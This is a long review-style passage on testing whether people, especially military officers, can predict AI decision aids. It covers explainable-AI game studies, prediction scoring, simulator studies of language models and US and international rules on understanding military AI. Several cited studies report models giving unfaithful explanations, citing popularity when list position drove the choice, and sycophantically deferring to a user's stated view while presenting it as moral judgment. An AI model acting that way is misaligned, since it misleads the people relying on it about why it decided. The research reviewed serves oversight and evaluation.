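Hoffman and colleagues warn against assuming that people who perform well with a system have a good mental model of it. They cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding was limited and sometimes wrong. They advise testing whether performance and understanding are related, for instance by comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers. As a shortcut, they suggest examining the mental models of 10 to 12 participants and, if these match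 performance, measuring only performance in later studies. That may be good enough for judging a design, but it would be risky for certifying officers, since a match across a dozen people is little evidence that the next candidate's performance reflects their understanding.

### The tank game

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), an updated version of the same guidance, cites a series of game studies as "compelling evidence" for asking people to reflect on a task. Oregon State University ran the main study with funding from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues first reported it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and gave a fuller account in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

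The researchers built their own game because commercial ones offer too many choices. By one estimate, a player of StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In the Oregon State game, the AI controls a tank surrounded by four objects, which may be forts, tanks, towns or cities, and must attack one of them at every turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with whatever health it has left, so losing health in one attack affects every later turn.

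The 124 participants had never taken an AI course, though 97 of them had played strategy games for at least ten hours. In a two-hour session, each person followed the AI through the same 14 decisions. They looked at the map, clicked on the object they thought the AI would attack and wrote down why. Then they saw what it did. What else they saw depended on their group, of which there were four with about 30 people each:

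- One group saw no explanation.
- Another saw heatmaps of the features, such as an object's health or size, that most affected the AI's estimates.
- A third saw bar charts that split the points the AI expected from each attack into six kinds, such as gains from damaging enemy forts and losses from damaging friendly ones.
- The last group saw both the heatmaps and the bars.

After the final decision, every participant described how the AI worked. The researchers scored these descriptions on four ideas worth 25 points each: the AI acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and deducted some for misconceptions. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the descriptions and agreed on 90% of the codes.

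### Better descriptions without better predictions

People who saw both explanations described the AI significantly better than people who saw none. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points. The bars seem to have contributed more than the heatmaps, whose separate effect could have been due to chance (p = 0.086).

The bars also exposed a flaw in the AI. While learning, it had sometimes attacked at random and occasionally hit its friends. Its estimates still included those losses after the random attacks had stopped, so it placed too little value on staying alive, as if surviving longer would lead it to hit its friends again. Only eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars, and their clicks alone could not have shown that they had noticed.

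No group was better than the others at predicting the AI's moves. Accuracy depended mostly on the decision. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right. On several others, every group did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. At the fourth decision, for example, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city, but the AI attacked an enemy fort instead, and 77% of all participants got this wrong. Nobody in the group that saw only the bars predicted the tenth decision. Participants showed no sign of improving over the session.

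The group that saw both explanations wrote the best descriptions but had the lowest accuracy of all groups on three decisions. The group that saw no explanations had the highest accuracy on the same three. On one of these, the sixth decision, a participant who had seen no explanations predicted correctly, reasoning that the target had the lowest health of the enemies. Another, who had seen both explanations, predicted wrongly, partly because they believed that the AI "attacks enemies with more HP" (health). The marking scheme awarded points for this belief and deducted points for thinking that the AI picks easy, weak targets. The belief was right as a general rule, but this decision was an exception.

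Information overload probably contributed. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. People who saw only the bars often predicted an attack by imagining what its bars would look like, and they mentioned the map less than any other group did. An officer who has studied an aid's displays might similarly reason about the next display and pay less attention to the river.

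Anderson and colleagues compared groups and did not check whether the individuals who described the AI well also predicted it well. Among people given no explanations, experience with strategy games had a correlation of 0.44 with description scores but only 0.09 with prediction scores. The two tests evidently depended on different things, though some of the difference may be noise, because with only 14 items a person who is right half the time on average will score anywhere from 5 to 9 about four times in five. Timing also matters, because people wrote their descriptions after seeing all 14 decisions but made their early predictions knowing almost nothing.

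Some players may have predicted the AI's next move correctly just by asking what they would do themselves. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier study of people predicting a game-playing network, found that heatmaps and plain screenshots helped them equally, and noted that the network's decisions "may happen to match our own".

### A second game, with the same split

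A later Oregon State experiment used a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which a player must get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. The AI rates each square by its chance of winning minus its chance of losing if it plays there. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, gave 34 people the original explanations of the AI's moves and 35 people a version redesigned to suit a wider range of users. Before each move, participants predicted which square the AI would choose, gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend.

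The redesign raised the average description score from 109 to 129 but seems to have made predictions worse. The gain in descriptions is uncertain. It was barely significant (p = 0.049) on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.10. The score also counted how often a person expressed each correct idea, so people who wrote more could score higher.

One result suggests why the two measures diverged. People with the redesigned explanations were about four times as likely to say that the AI picks squares with high scores. That statement is true and earned points, but it helps someone predict a move only if they can also work out which square will score highest. Similarly, an officer who says that the aid "chooses the plan with the best balance of speed and risk" may be unable to predict which plan it will choose.

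### When a wrong prediction is nearly right

Dodge and Burnett (2020), two of the researchers behind the tank game, give three reasons in *Position* to doubt the prediction task. Some decisions were so easy that almost everyone predicted them correctly, and others so hard that almost nobody did, so the scores could not separate good explanations from bad ones. The fourteen decisions were also a "tiny peephole" onto the behaviour of an AI that had trained on 30,000 games. Finally, the researchers saw no simple, rigorous way to give partial credit, which matters because nearly every prediction will be wrong in a game with many possible moves.

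Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, proposed basing partial credit on the AI's own estimates. They had 86 people predict four moves on the 36-square board. Ten people got the first move right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. On the second move, 62% of participants chose the same wrong square, which the AI had ranked among its best four. Right-or-wrong scoring gives them zero, the same score as someone who chose a useless square.

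Their simplest measure is loss in value. If V(a) is the AI's estimate for action a, a\* is the action it took and p is the action the person predicted, then

loss in value = V(a\*) − V(p).

Loss in rank instead counts how many places p stands below a\* on the AI's list.

Suppose the AI in the tank game values its four targets at 31, 29, −284 and −313 points, and a person predicts that it will attack the second.

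| Target | AI's estimate | Right or wrong | Loss in rank | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacked) | 31 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| B (predicted) | 29 | Wrong | 1 | 2 |
| C | −284 | Wrong | 2 | 315 |
| D | −313 | Wrong | 3 | 344 |

If an examiner turns each loss into a percentage, with 100% for the AI's choice and 0% for its last choice, the same prediction earns 0% when scored as right or wrong, 67% by rank and 99% by value. The example uses the AI's actual estimates at its first decision, except that the AI really valued target B at −28. With that figure, only the value score would change, falling to 83%, because the AI clearly preferred A in the real case but nearly chose B in the invented one.

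### Whether partial credit reveals more

The evidence so far is mixed. When Koujalgi and colleagues scored their 86 participants' predictions by rank, they found one significant difference among eight groups given different explanations, on the first move only (p = 0.042). They had found none when they scored predictions as right or wrong. Given how many comparisons they made, one result at that level could easily be chance. They also rescored the predictions from the tank game by rank and by value, and the four groups still did not differ. They concede that some decisions are easy to predict. In the board game, 80 people predicted the fourth move because it won the game, and any scoring method should reflect how easy that was.

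Hamid, Dodge and colleagues were more enthusiastic in *Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper. They rescored 17 predictions from each of their 69 participants. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the original and redesigned explanations on one move, while loss in value showed differences on six. The researchers saw these differences on a chart, and three of the paper's four authors had helped devise loss in value, so the count of six is weak evidence by itself.

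The results for the six individual moves are more persuasive. The redesigned version listed the AI's five best options each time it moved, and participants used the latest list to predict the next move. This worked on three of the six moves, where the game was continuing much as before. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list out of date, but participants with the redesigned version still chose the listed squares significantly more often than the other participants did. An officer could make the same mistake by predicting from the aid's last ranking after the enemy has moved.

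The choice of scoring method can also change who does well, and so could change who passes a licensing exam. When predictions were scored by value, women predicted the AI significantly better than men with both versions of the explanations, but this difference did not appear when predictions were scored as right or wrong.

### Where partial credit could mislead an examiner

Graded scoring makes it easier to score well without knowing the AI. If C and D in the worked example are friendly, a person who knows only that the tank should not shoot its friends can toss a coin between A and B and lose one point on average, while someone guessing among all four would lose about 165. Similarly, any competent officer would probably name one of the aid's better plans without knowing the aid. The examiner therefore has even more need of a baseline from officers who have never seen the aid, unless the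 test uses cases in which the aid prefers a plan that most officers would reject.

The values are also the AI's own estimates, and they can be wrong. In the tank game they included losses from random attacks that the AI no longer made. Partial credit depends on how much lower the AI rated the predicted move than the one it chose, but a commander may care about other differences between them. If an aid rates the town bridge at 0.71 and the ford at 0.70, an officer who predicts the ford loses almost no credit, although the two plans could lead to very different casualties. A small error in a report could also reverse such a close ranking, so the officer ought to know that the choice was close. An examiner could test this by having the officer rank all the plans and predict how far apart the aid will rate them.

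Some AI systems don't give a number to each option. Koujalgi and colleagues note that their method needs those numbers, and that if a system returns only its chosen action, predictions can be marked only right or wrong. A buyer who wants exams that give partial credit would have to require the numbers in the contract.

All three experiments asked players to predict one move at a time and then showed them what the AI had done, so a mistake never carried over into the next question. Planning usually requires predicting several steps ahead. For example, an officer may want to know what the aid will recommend once the bridge has been blown and the ford is under fire. A person who predicts each move correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will predict five moves in a row correctly only about 33% of the time.

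## People and machines predicting language models

In the tank and board games, people predicted one action from a fixed list, but a language model produces text. An aid that uses one might read the staff's reports on the three river crossings and write a page of advice. No officer could predict that page word for word, so an examiner would first have to decide what counts as a correct prediction.

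### What changes when the output is text

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use summaries to illustrate why open-ended outputs are hard to predict. Suppose a model explains that it always includes the people and places named in a document. Many different summaries would do that, so someone who rightly believes the explanation will still write a summary unlike the model's. One solution they suggest is to show the person the model's real output among several fakes and ask which is real. An officer could be asked to pick the aid's real assessment out of four. Good fakes would be hard to write, because the officer might recognise the aid's style without knowing how it weighs plans.

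Most researchers avoid the problem by using questions with two possible answers. An examiner could similarly ask only which plan the aid will recommend, but the test would then not cover most of what the commander reads.

Wording can also change what a model outputs. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code that picks a random number. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not really the maximum, and the model gave the wrong range for the number in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same, so knowing it would not have helped anyone predict the mistake.

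*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, which limits how well anyone can predict its answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well an ideal predictor would do if it always named the model's most likely answer. Compared with predictors that saw no explanations, it would have made 91% fewer errors for one model and 78% fewer for the other. An examiner who set a pass mark without checking this limit might demand a score that nobody could reach.

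Language models can also explain their outputs fluently, but these explanations are not always faithful. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually drives the output. Karvonen's team asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. An aid might similarly favour whichever plan the staff listed first but say it chose the plan for its speed.

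### Generality and precision

Chen and colleagues proposed two measures of how well an explanation lets people predict a model's answers to new questions. Precision is how often the predictions are right. Generality is how varied the questions are that the explanation lets a person predict. Both count only questions to which the explanation implies an answer. If there are *n* such questions, then

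precision = (1 / *n*) × Σ [*h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*)],

where *h*(*x*) is the answer the person expects to question *x* and *o*(*x*) is the model's actual answer. The square bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not.

generality = 1 − (1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) × Σ α(*x*, *y*),

where α(*x*, *y*) is the similarity of two different questions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of them. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words that appear in both questions by the number that appear in either, after leaving out common words such as "the".

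Suppose an officer asks an AI aid whether tanks can use the northern ford tonight. The aid answers no and explains that the water is 1.5 metres deep and the tanks cannot cross water deeper than 1.2 metres. An examiner then asks four more questions.

| New question | Answer the explanation implies | Aid's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the tanks use the ford if the water falls to 1 metre? | Yes | Yes | Match |
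| Can the tanks use the ford if the water rises to 2 metres? | No | No | Match |
| Can the tanks cross the southern stream, which is half a metre deep? | Yes | No | Miss |
| Can the supply trucks use the town bridge? | None | Yes | Not counted |

Two of the three counted predictions match, so precision is 67%. If the two questions about the ford have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.35 to the question about the stream, the average similarity is 0.5 and generality is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the examiner replaced the stream question with one about a third depth at the same ford, all three similarities might be 0.8. Generality would fall to 0.2, while precision might rise to 100%. An officer with that explanation could predict the aid perfectly at that ford but nowhere else.

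Neither measure penalises an explanation for the questions it leaves unanswered, such as the one about the trucks. For this reason, Hase and Bansal had required an answer to every item. In one of Chen's experiments, the explanations implied answers to only about 59% of the questions that language models had written to test them.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then among the strongest models. Many of their questions needed several steps of reasoning. One asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer yes again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

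People had to get 9 of 11 questions right on a qualifying exam before judging what each explanation implied about the new questions. On these yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It made little difference whether the model wrote its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) or justified its answer afterwards. Chen's team considered these scores low, since a coin toss would get 50%. But they did not measure how well people could predict the models without explanations, so the scores do not show how much the explanations helped.

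The researchers also had people rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and logical it seemed. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02). Noise in the ratings does not explain this, because different raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. Training a model to give explanations people like may therefore not make the model any easier to predict.

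### People predicting with and without an explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first after seeing only its answer to a starting question and then after also seeing its explanation. The instructions told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a net gain of 14 correct answers in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the accuracy gain might come from practice, since everyone predicted without explanations first. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss and should worry an examiner more, because an officer who reads an aid's explanations could become much more confident in predicting it without becoming much better at it.

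How the researchers altered the question affected accuracy more than the explanation did. When they added background facts to the starting question, the explanation raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When they reversed an assumption in it, such as by asking whether a president would visit Berlin after first asking whether the king of France did, the explanation raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, which is still worse than guessing. For follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 56% to 54% with the explanation.

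The volunteers' written reasons show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that directly covered the follow-up question. They often did not help when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation never mentioned. Some explanations misled volunteers. For example, one compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous. The study cites this as a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

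Many volunteers also began by assuming the model would answer the follow-up the same way as the starting question. This is a sensible first guess when the change to the question is small, but an examiner testing whether an officer can tell when an aid will change its recommendation should include enough cases where it does.

### How people generalise from a few answers

Officers will also form expectations about an aid from the answers they happen to see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from mathematics to law.

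For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other. When expectations did change, they did so consistently enough that a small language model could learn to predict from the text of the two questions whether a change would occur. People seem to treat a model somewhat like a human expert, expecting one that succeeds at college physics to also succeed at elementary arithmetic.

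Language models do not always have such orderly abilities, and this can make a better model worse in use. The researchers measure performance in use as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of use that people give to question *x* when they have model *f*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. Take one of their examples, with simple numbers added. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. If people notice that A can do only arithmetic, they use it for nothing else, and it is right every time. If they see B solve a hard calculus problem and conclude that it can do all mathematics, they may use it equally for all three subjects, and it is right two times in three. B answers every question that A can and more, but it does worse because people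 expect too much of it.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how this would affect real models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them. Larger models could do worse when mistakes had serious consequences, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The estimate simulated how people's beliefs change instead of observing people using language models, and it tested models from 2024. The mechanism still matters for a commander, because an officer who has watched an aid plan a difficult river crossing may assume, without evidence, that it can also plan a road march.

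### Why researchers replaced people with machines

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a machine predictor, a language model that takes the prediction test in place of a person. Papers usually call it a simulator. In Mayne's experiment, five machine predictors predicted 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with and without explanations, for a total of 1.26 million predictions. The January study had 28 people make 700 in each round. Researchers can also give a machine the same item twice without it remembering the first attempt, which removes the practice effect found in experiments with people.

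Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was a fair substitute for people. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 among people. On a task about which of two replies readers would prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. An older model's agreement with people on that task was only 0.06.

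In the January study, a machine judge made the same prediction as the volunteers on only about 60% of the questions that both answered. Averaged over three explained models, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker machine judge, about 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for the volunteers. The machine judges could decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from answering more often.

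Machines are most useful for comparing many kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, a passage and another model's answer to a question about it. GPT-5 mini then predicted the other model's answer to a second question about the passage. Across 1,204 pairs of questions and three models, the gains in exactly correct predictions were as follows.

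| What the machine predictor received | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's justification, written after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

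Fluent prose added little, and a plain statement of which sentence had mattered helped much more. Written reasoning gave a large gain, but much of it was not specific to the model being predicted. When Hong and Roth used Llama-3-8B's reasoning to predict its own answers, the gain was 24.0 points. Using the same reasoning to predict the other two models still gave an average gain of 18.2 points, so most of what the predictor learned was evidently about the passage. No people took part, so it is unknown whether these kinds of explanation would rank in the same order for officers.

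### How a machine can pass without the explanation

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues looked more closely at how machine predictors reach their answers. They used models that classify texts, such as short biographies by profession or comments by emotion, and gave a machine predictor examples of each model's outputs with several kinds of explanation. The model had misclassified half of the test items.

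They also ran the test with no examples and no explanations. The machine predictor received only the task and the class names, so it had to classify the texts itself. It still matched the model on more than 70% of items for several sets of texts. The model was wrong on half the items, so even a predictor that matched all of its correct answers would need to match at least 40% of its mistakes to reach that score (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%). As with the students who predicted the income model, balancing the items does not remove the advantage of making the same mistakes, and language models may share many mistakes with the models they predict.

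Explanations improved predictions only slightly, and the predictor often gave the same answers with and without them. Telling the predictor to imitate the other model generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, perhaps because the predictor could not easily do the task by itself.

Poché and colleagues found that hiding the names of the classes, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did with their wines and mushrooms, creates another shortcut. They made up an explanation that only named the class the model had chosen, so that the predictor learned, for example, that "Class 0" meant surgeon. This explanation reveals nothing about how the model decides, yet it outperformed every genuine explanation of the same family. An examiner who hides what an aid's categories mean would therefore have to check that the study material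 does not reveal those meanings.

The experiments used machine predictors that were small by current standards, with at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and did not let them reason at length. Stronger predictors might use explanations better or need them even less.

### Whether strong predictors gain from explanations

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested much stronger machine predictors on behaviour that was harder to guess. An AI agent searched tens of thousands of conversations for surprising outputs, such as the mistake about "max" and "min". For each one, it edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. The researchers turned the results into statements that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a statement as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage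 points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A machine predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each statement was true.

Some predictors could also use tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. None of the three tools improved predictions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or by other strong models from OpenAI and Google. The tools changed some predictions, but the improvements and errors they caused cancelled out. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included that link only 0.6% of the time.

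The researchers also tried the models' own explanations, which did not help any of the five predictors, from the fairly weak Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8.

Mayne's results point the other way. Mayne and colleagues gave models short descriptions of people, such as patients or employees, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the patient had heart disease. They then looked in the same data for a real person who differed in at most two features, and had machine predictors guess the model's answer for that person with and without its first explanation. They measured the benefit as

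normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalised gain is the share of errors it removes, 0.06 / 0.20 or 30%. Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

Both studies may be right, because they tested different things. Mayne's models answered a yes-or-no question about a short list of facts, so an explanation could name the ones that mattered. Karvonen's cases were selected to be surprising, so the obvious reason was more likely to be wrong. The predictor also saw the model's whole response, which may have already revealed much of what an explanation would add. Stronger predictors probably gain less, as in the January study, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because even Gemma-3-12B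 gained nothing from the models' own explanations in Karvonen's test.

An aid that scores three plans on a fixed list of factors is closer to Mayne's case. An aid that writes free text from untidy reports is closer to Karvonen's, and its explanations are less trustworthy as study material for an exam.

Mayne's positive result also has limits. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the predictors kept about nine tenths of the benefit, so the explanations mostly conveyed how models in general approach such cases. For 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one such case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers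 swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on such moral dilemmas, with a normalised gain of 6% compared with 43% on diabetes, which is a poor sign for systems that help decide whom to attack.

### Training models to be predictable

Developers can train a model to give explanations that help others predict its outputs. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models of up to 235 billion parameters. They added a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and ran the model with and without it. If a machine predictor could use the model's written reasoning to predict its answer when the cue was absent, training reinforced that reasoning. If not, the model rewrote the reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the researchers trained it on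 the new version.

In one question, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and added that they thought it was not. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but presented its answer, "no", as a moral judgment. After training, the model first concluded in its reasoning that most people would find the act wrong, then stated that it would adjust its response to the user's view. It still answered "no", so the training had made the user's influence visible but had not removed it.

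On one set of questions, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the machine predictor caught from 12% to 87%, while it wrongly attributed the answer to the cue in fewer than 3% of the other cases. For ordinary variations of a question, with no planted cue, the gain was only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions it came from changes in the models' answers, not from better reasoning. Training also hardly helped with cues that argued against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. An enemy's false report that a bridge is unusable would be such a cue.

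Karvonen and colleagues trained models on their collection of surprising behaviours instead of planted cues. In one version, a model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its own behaviour. Both models they trained improved substantially, including on types of conversation absent from training, and predicted nearly as well as Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversation. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour no better than another model trained on the same facts about Qwen3-8B, so the results did not show that a model has special access to its own workings.

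In the other version, models learned to write open-ended explanations of what they had done. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's stated opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had affected the answer and in 82% of the cases where it had not. It had almost never mentioned the opinion before training, so it had learned to give a new reason without learning when that reason was true. A much larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, at 61% and 31%.

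Because the trained explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, they helped weak machine predictors and made strong ones worse. Their effect on officers is unknown. An officer who has never seen the aid might benefit as the weak predictors did, while an experienced one might abandon correct expectations. A supplier that advertises higher scores from a machine predictor should therefore also show results from people with different amounts of experience.

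### A machine's score and a particular officer

A machine predictor's score depends on the aid, its explanations and the machine. If a machine correctly predicts 85% of an aid's recommendations, that figure is the same whether an officer has used the aid for a month or has never seen it.

Even a machine that perfectly represented a typical officer would often differ from the individual officer who has to pass, because people differ from one another. In Chen's experiments, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but the people agreed only moderately on one task and weakly on the other. In the January study, the machine judge differed from the volunteers on four questions in ten.

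Machines and officers also fail for different reasons. A machine predictor may score well because it shares the aid's mistakes, as Poché's did, but an officer with different training may not share them. An officer may also be tired, or remember one striking failure of the aid and expect it everywhere. The officer's training, fatigue and memory affect whether they will notice a bad recommendation, but not the machine's score.

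Machines can still help to write the questions. A learned aid comes with no list of exceptions like the pilots' 64 knots, but the method Karvonen and colleagues used searches for them and measures each by repeated trials. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars with a strong model and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. Examiners would have to try the questions on officers before using them, because a question that a machine gets wrong may be easy for a person who knows the ground.

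## What armed forces require and what experiments with soldiers measured

Armed forces already have rules about how well people must understand the AI they use. The rules are loosely worded, and the American and international ones described below specify no test that a person must pass. Two studies published in 2026 gave AI advice to serving soldiers and officer cadets. They measured whether participants acted on the advice, not whether they could have predicted it.

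### The American directive on weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

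Several clauses concern what operators and commanders know. The military services must set up training so that they "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with the system. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and the tactics for using it. Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

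The interface clause comes closest to requiring prediction, but it concerns how tasks are divided between the operator and the weapon. An operator may know that the weapon will choose the next target by itself without knowing which target it will choose.

The directive also requires tests to give confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" against an enemy who adapts. A weapon could pass by doing what its engineers anticipated, even if the soldier using it would have expected something else. A soldier might also understand in general how a weapon works and still be unable to anticipate its choices in a confused battle. The Pentagon asks that weapons be predictable and that people understand them, but the directive does not require anyone to check whether those people can predict what a weapon will do.

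The Pentagon adopted a broader requirement in 2020 as one of its five ethical principles for AI. Under the "Traceable" principle, the department must develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". For the officer at the river, that might include knowing what kinds of terrain the aid was trained on, which would help in guessing where it will go wrong.

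### International wording

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries supported the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Its Provision G, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), urges states to train "personnel who use or approve the use" of military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". This wording suits a decision aid better than the weapons directive's does, because it applies to any military AI and includes the commander who only approves what the aid recommends.

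Provision G also says the training is meant to help people make judgments that fit the situation and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. A provisional text from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would require measuring it, but the clause sets no level at which it becomes unacceptable.

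### Certificates without a pass mark

| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Check on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, training | Operators and commanders | How the system's autonomy functions, what it can do and its limits | None named, though the services review the training periodically |
| Directive 3000.09, certification | Operators | The system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics | A certificate that they have had training |
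| Pentagon principle, "Traceable" | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, how developers built it and how to use it | None named |
| Political Declaration, Provision G | People who use AI or approve its use | Its capabilities and limitations | None named |

Reactor operators have a published list of what they must know and must score at least 80% on a written exam. The certificate under Directive 3000.09 records that an operator has had the training, not what the operator learned. Commanders must also be trained, but only operators must be certified.

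The Department of Defense wants numerical standards for the machine, and one of its senior officials oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Officials must also work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the AI principles into practice. Those principles include one about appropriate understanding, so the Pentagon could write a test of people's understanding without changing the directive.

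There is a reasonable case for the loose wording, because a soldier who launches a drone and a general who approves a campaign plan need to know different things, and a single threshold would suit neither. But a word like "appropriate" also lets an hour of slides count as training. The nuclear regulator accounts for differences between roles by giving senior operators an additional exam.

### Whether the directive reaches a planning aid

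Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". An aid that ranks river crossings therefore seems to fall outside it, even if lives depend on the ranking. Targeting software is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying potential targets, pointing them out to operators and prioritizing them, but it describes them as functions of a weapon system.

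*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, its duties to train and certify people would extend to users of that software. Those duties would probably still not cover an aid that chooses between plans, but the "Traceable" principle would, because it refers to the department's AI in general.

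### Changes under way in 2026

These rules were under revision in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, so the 2023 wording may change.

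The memorandum also ordered a new AI curriculum within 120 days. Staff would learn to use AI in line with official guidance and would "maintain literacy on the current AI frontier, including its capabilities, limitations, and implications". This is general knowledge of AI, so an officer could know that language models sometimes invent facts without knowing that a particular aid prioritizes speed over avoiding casualties.

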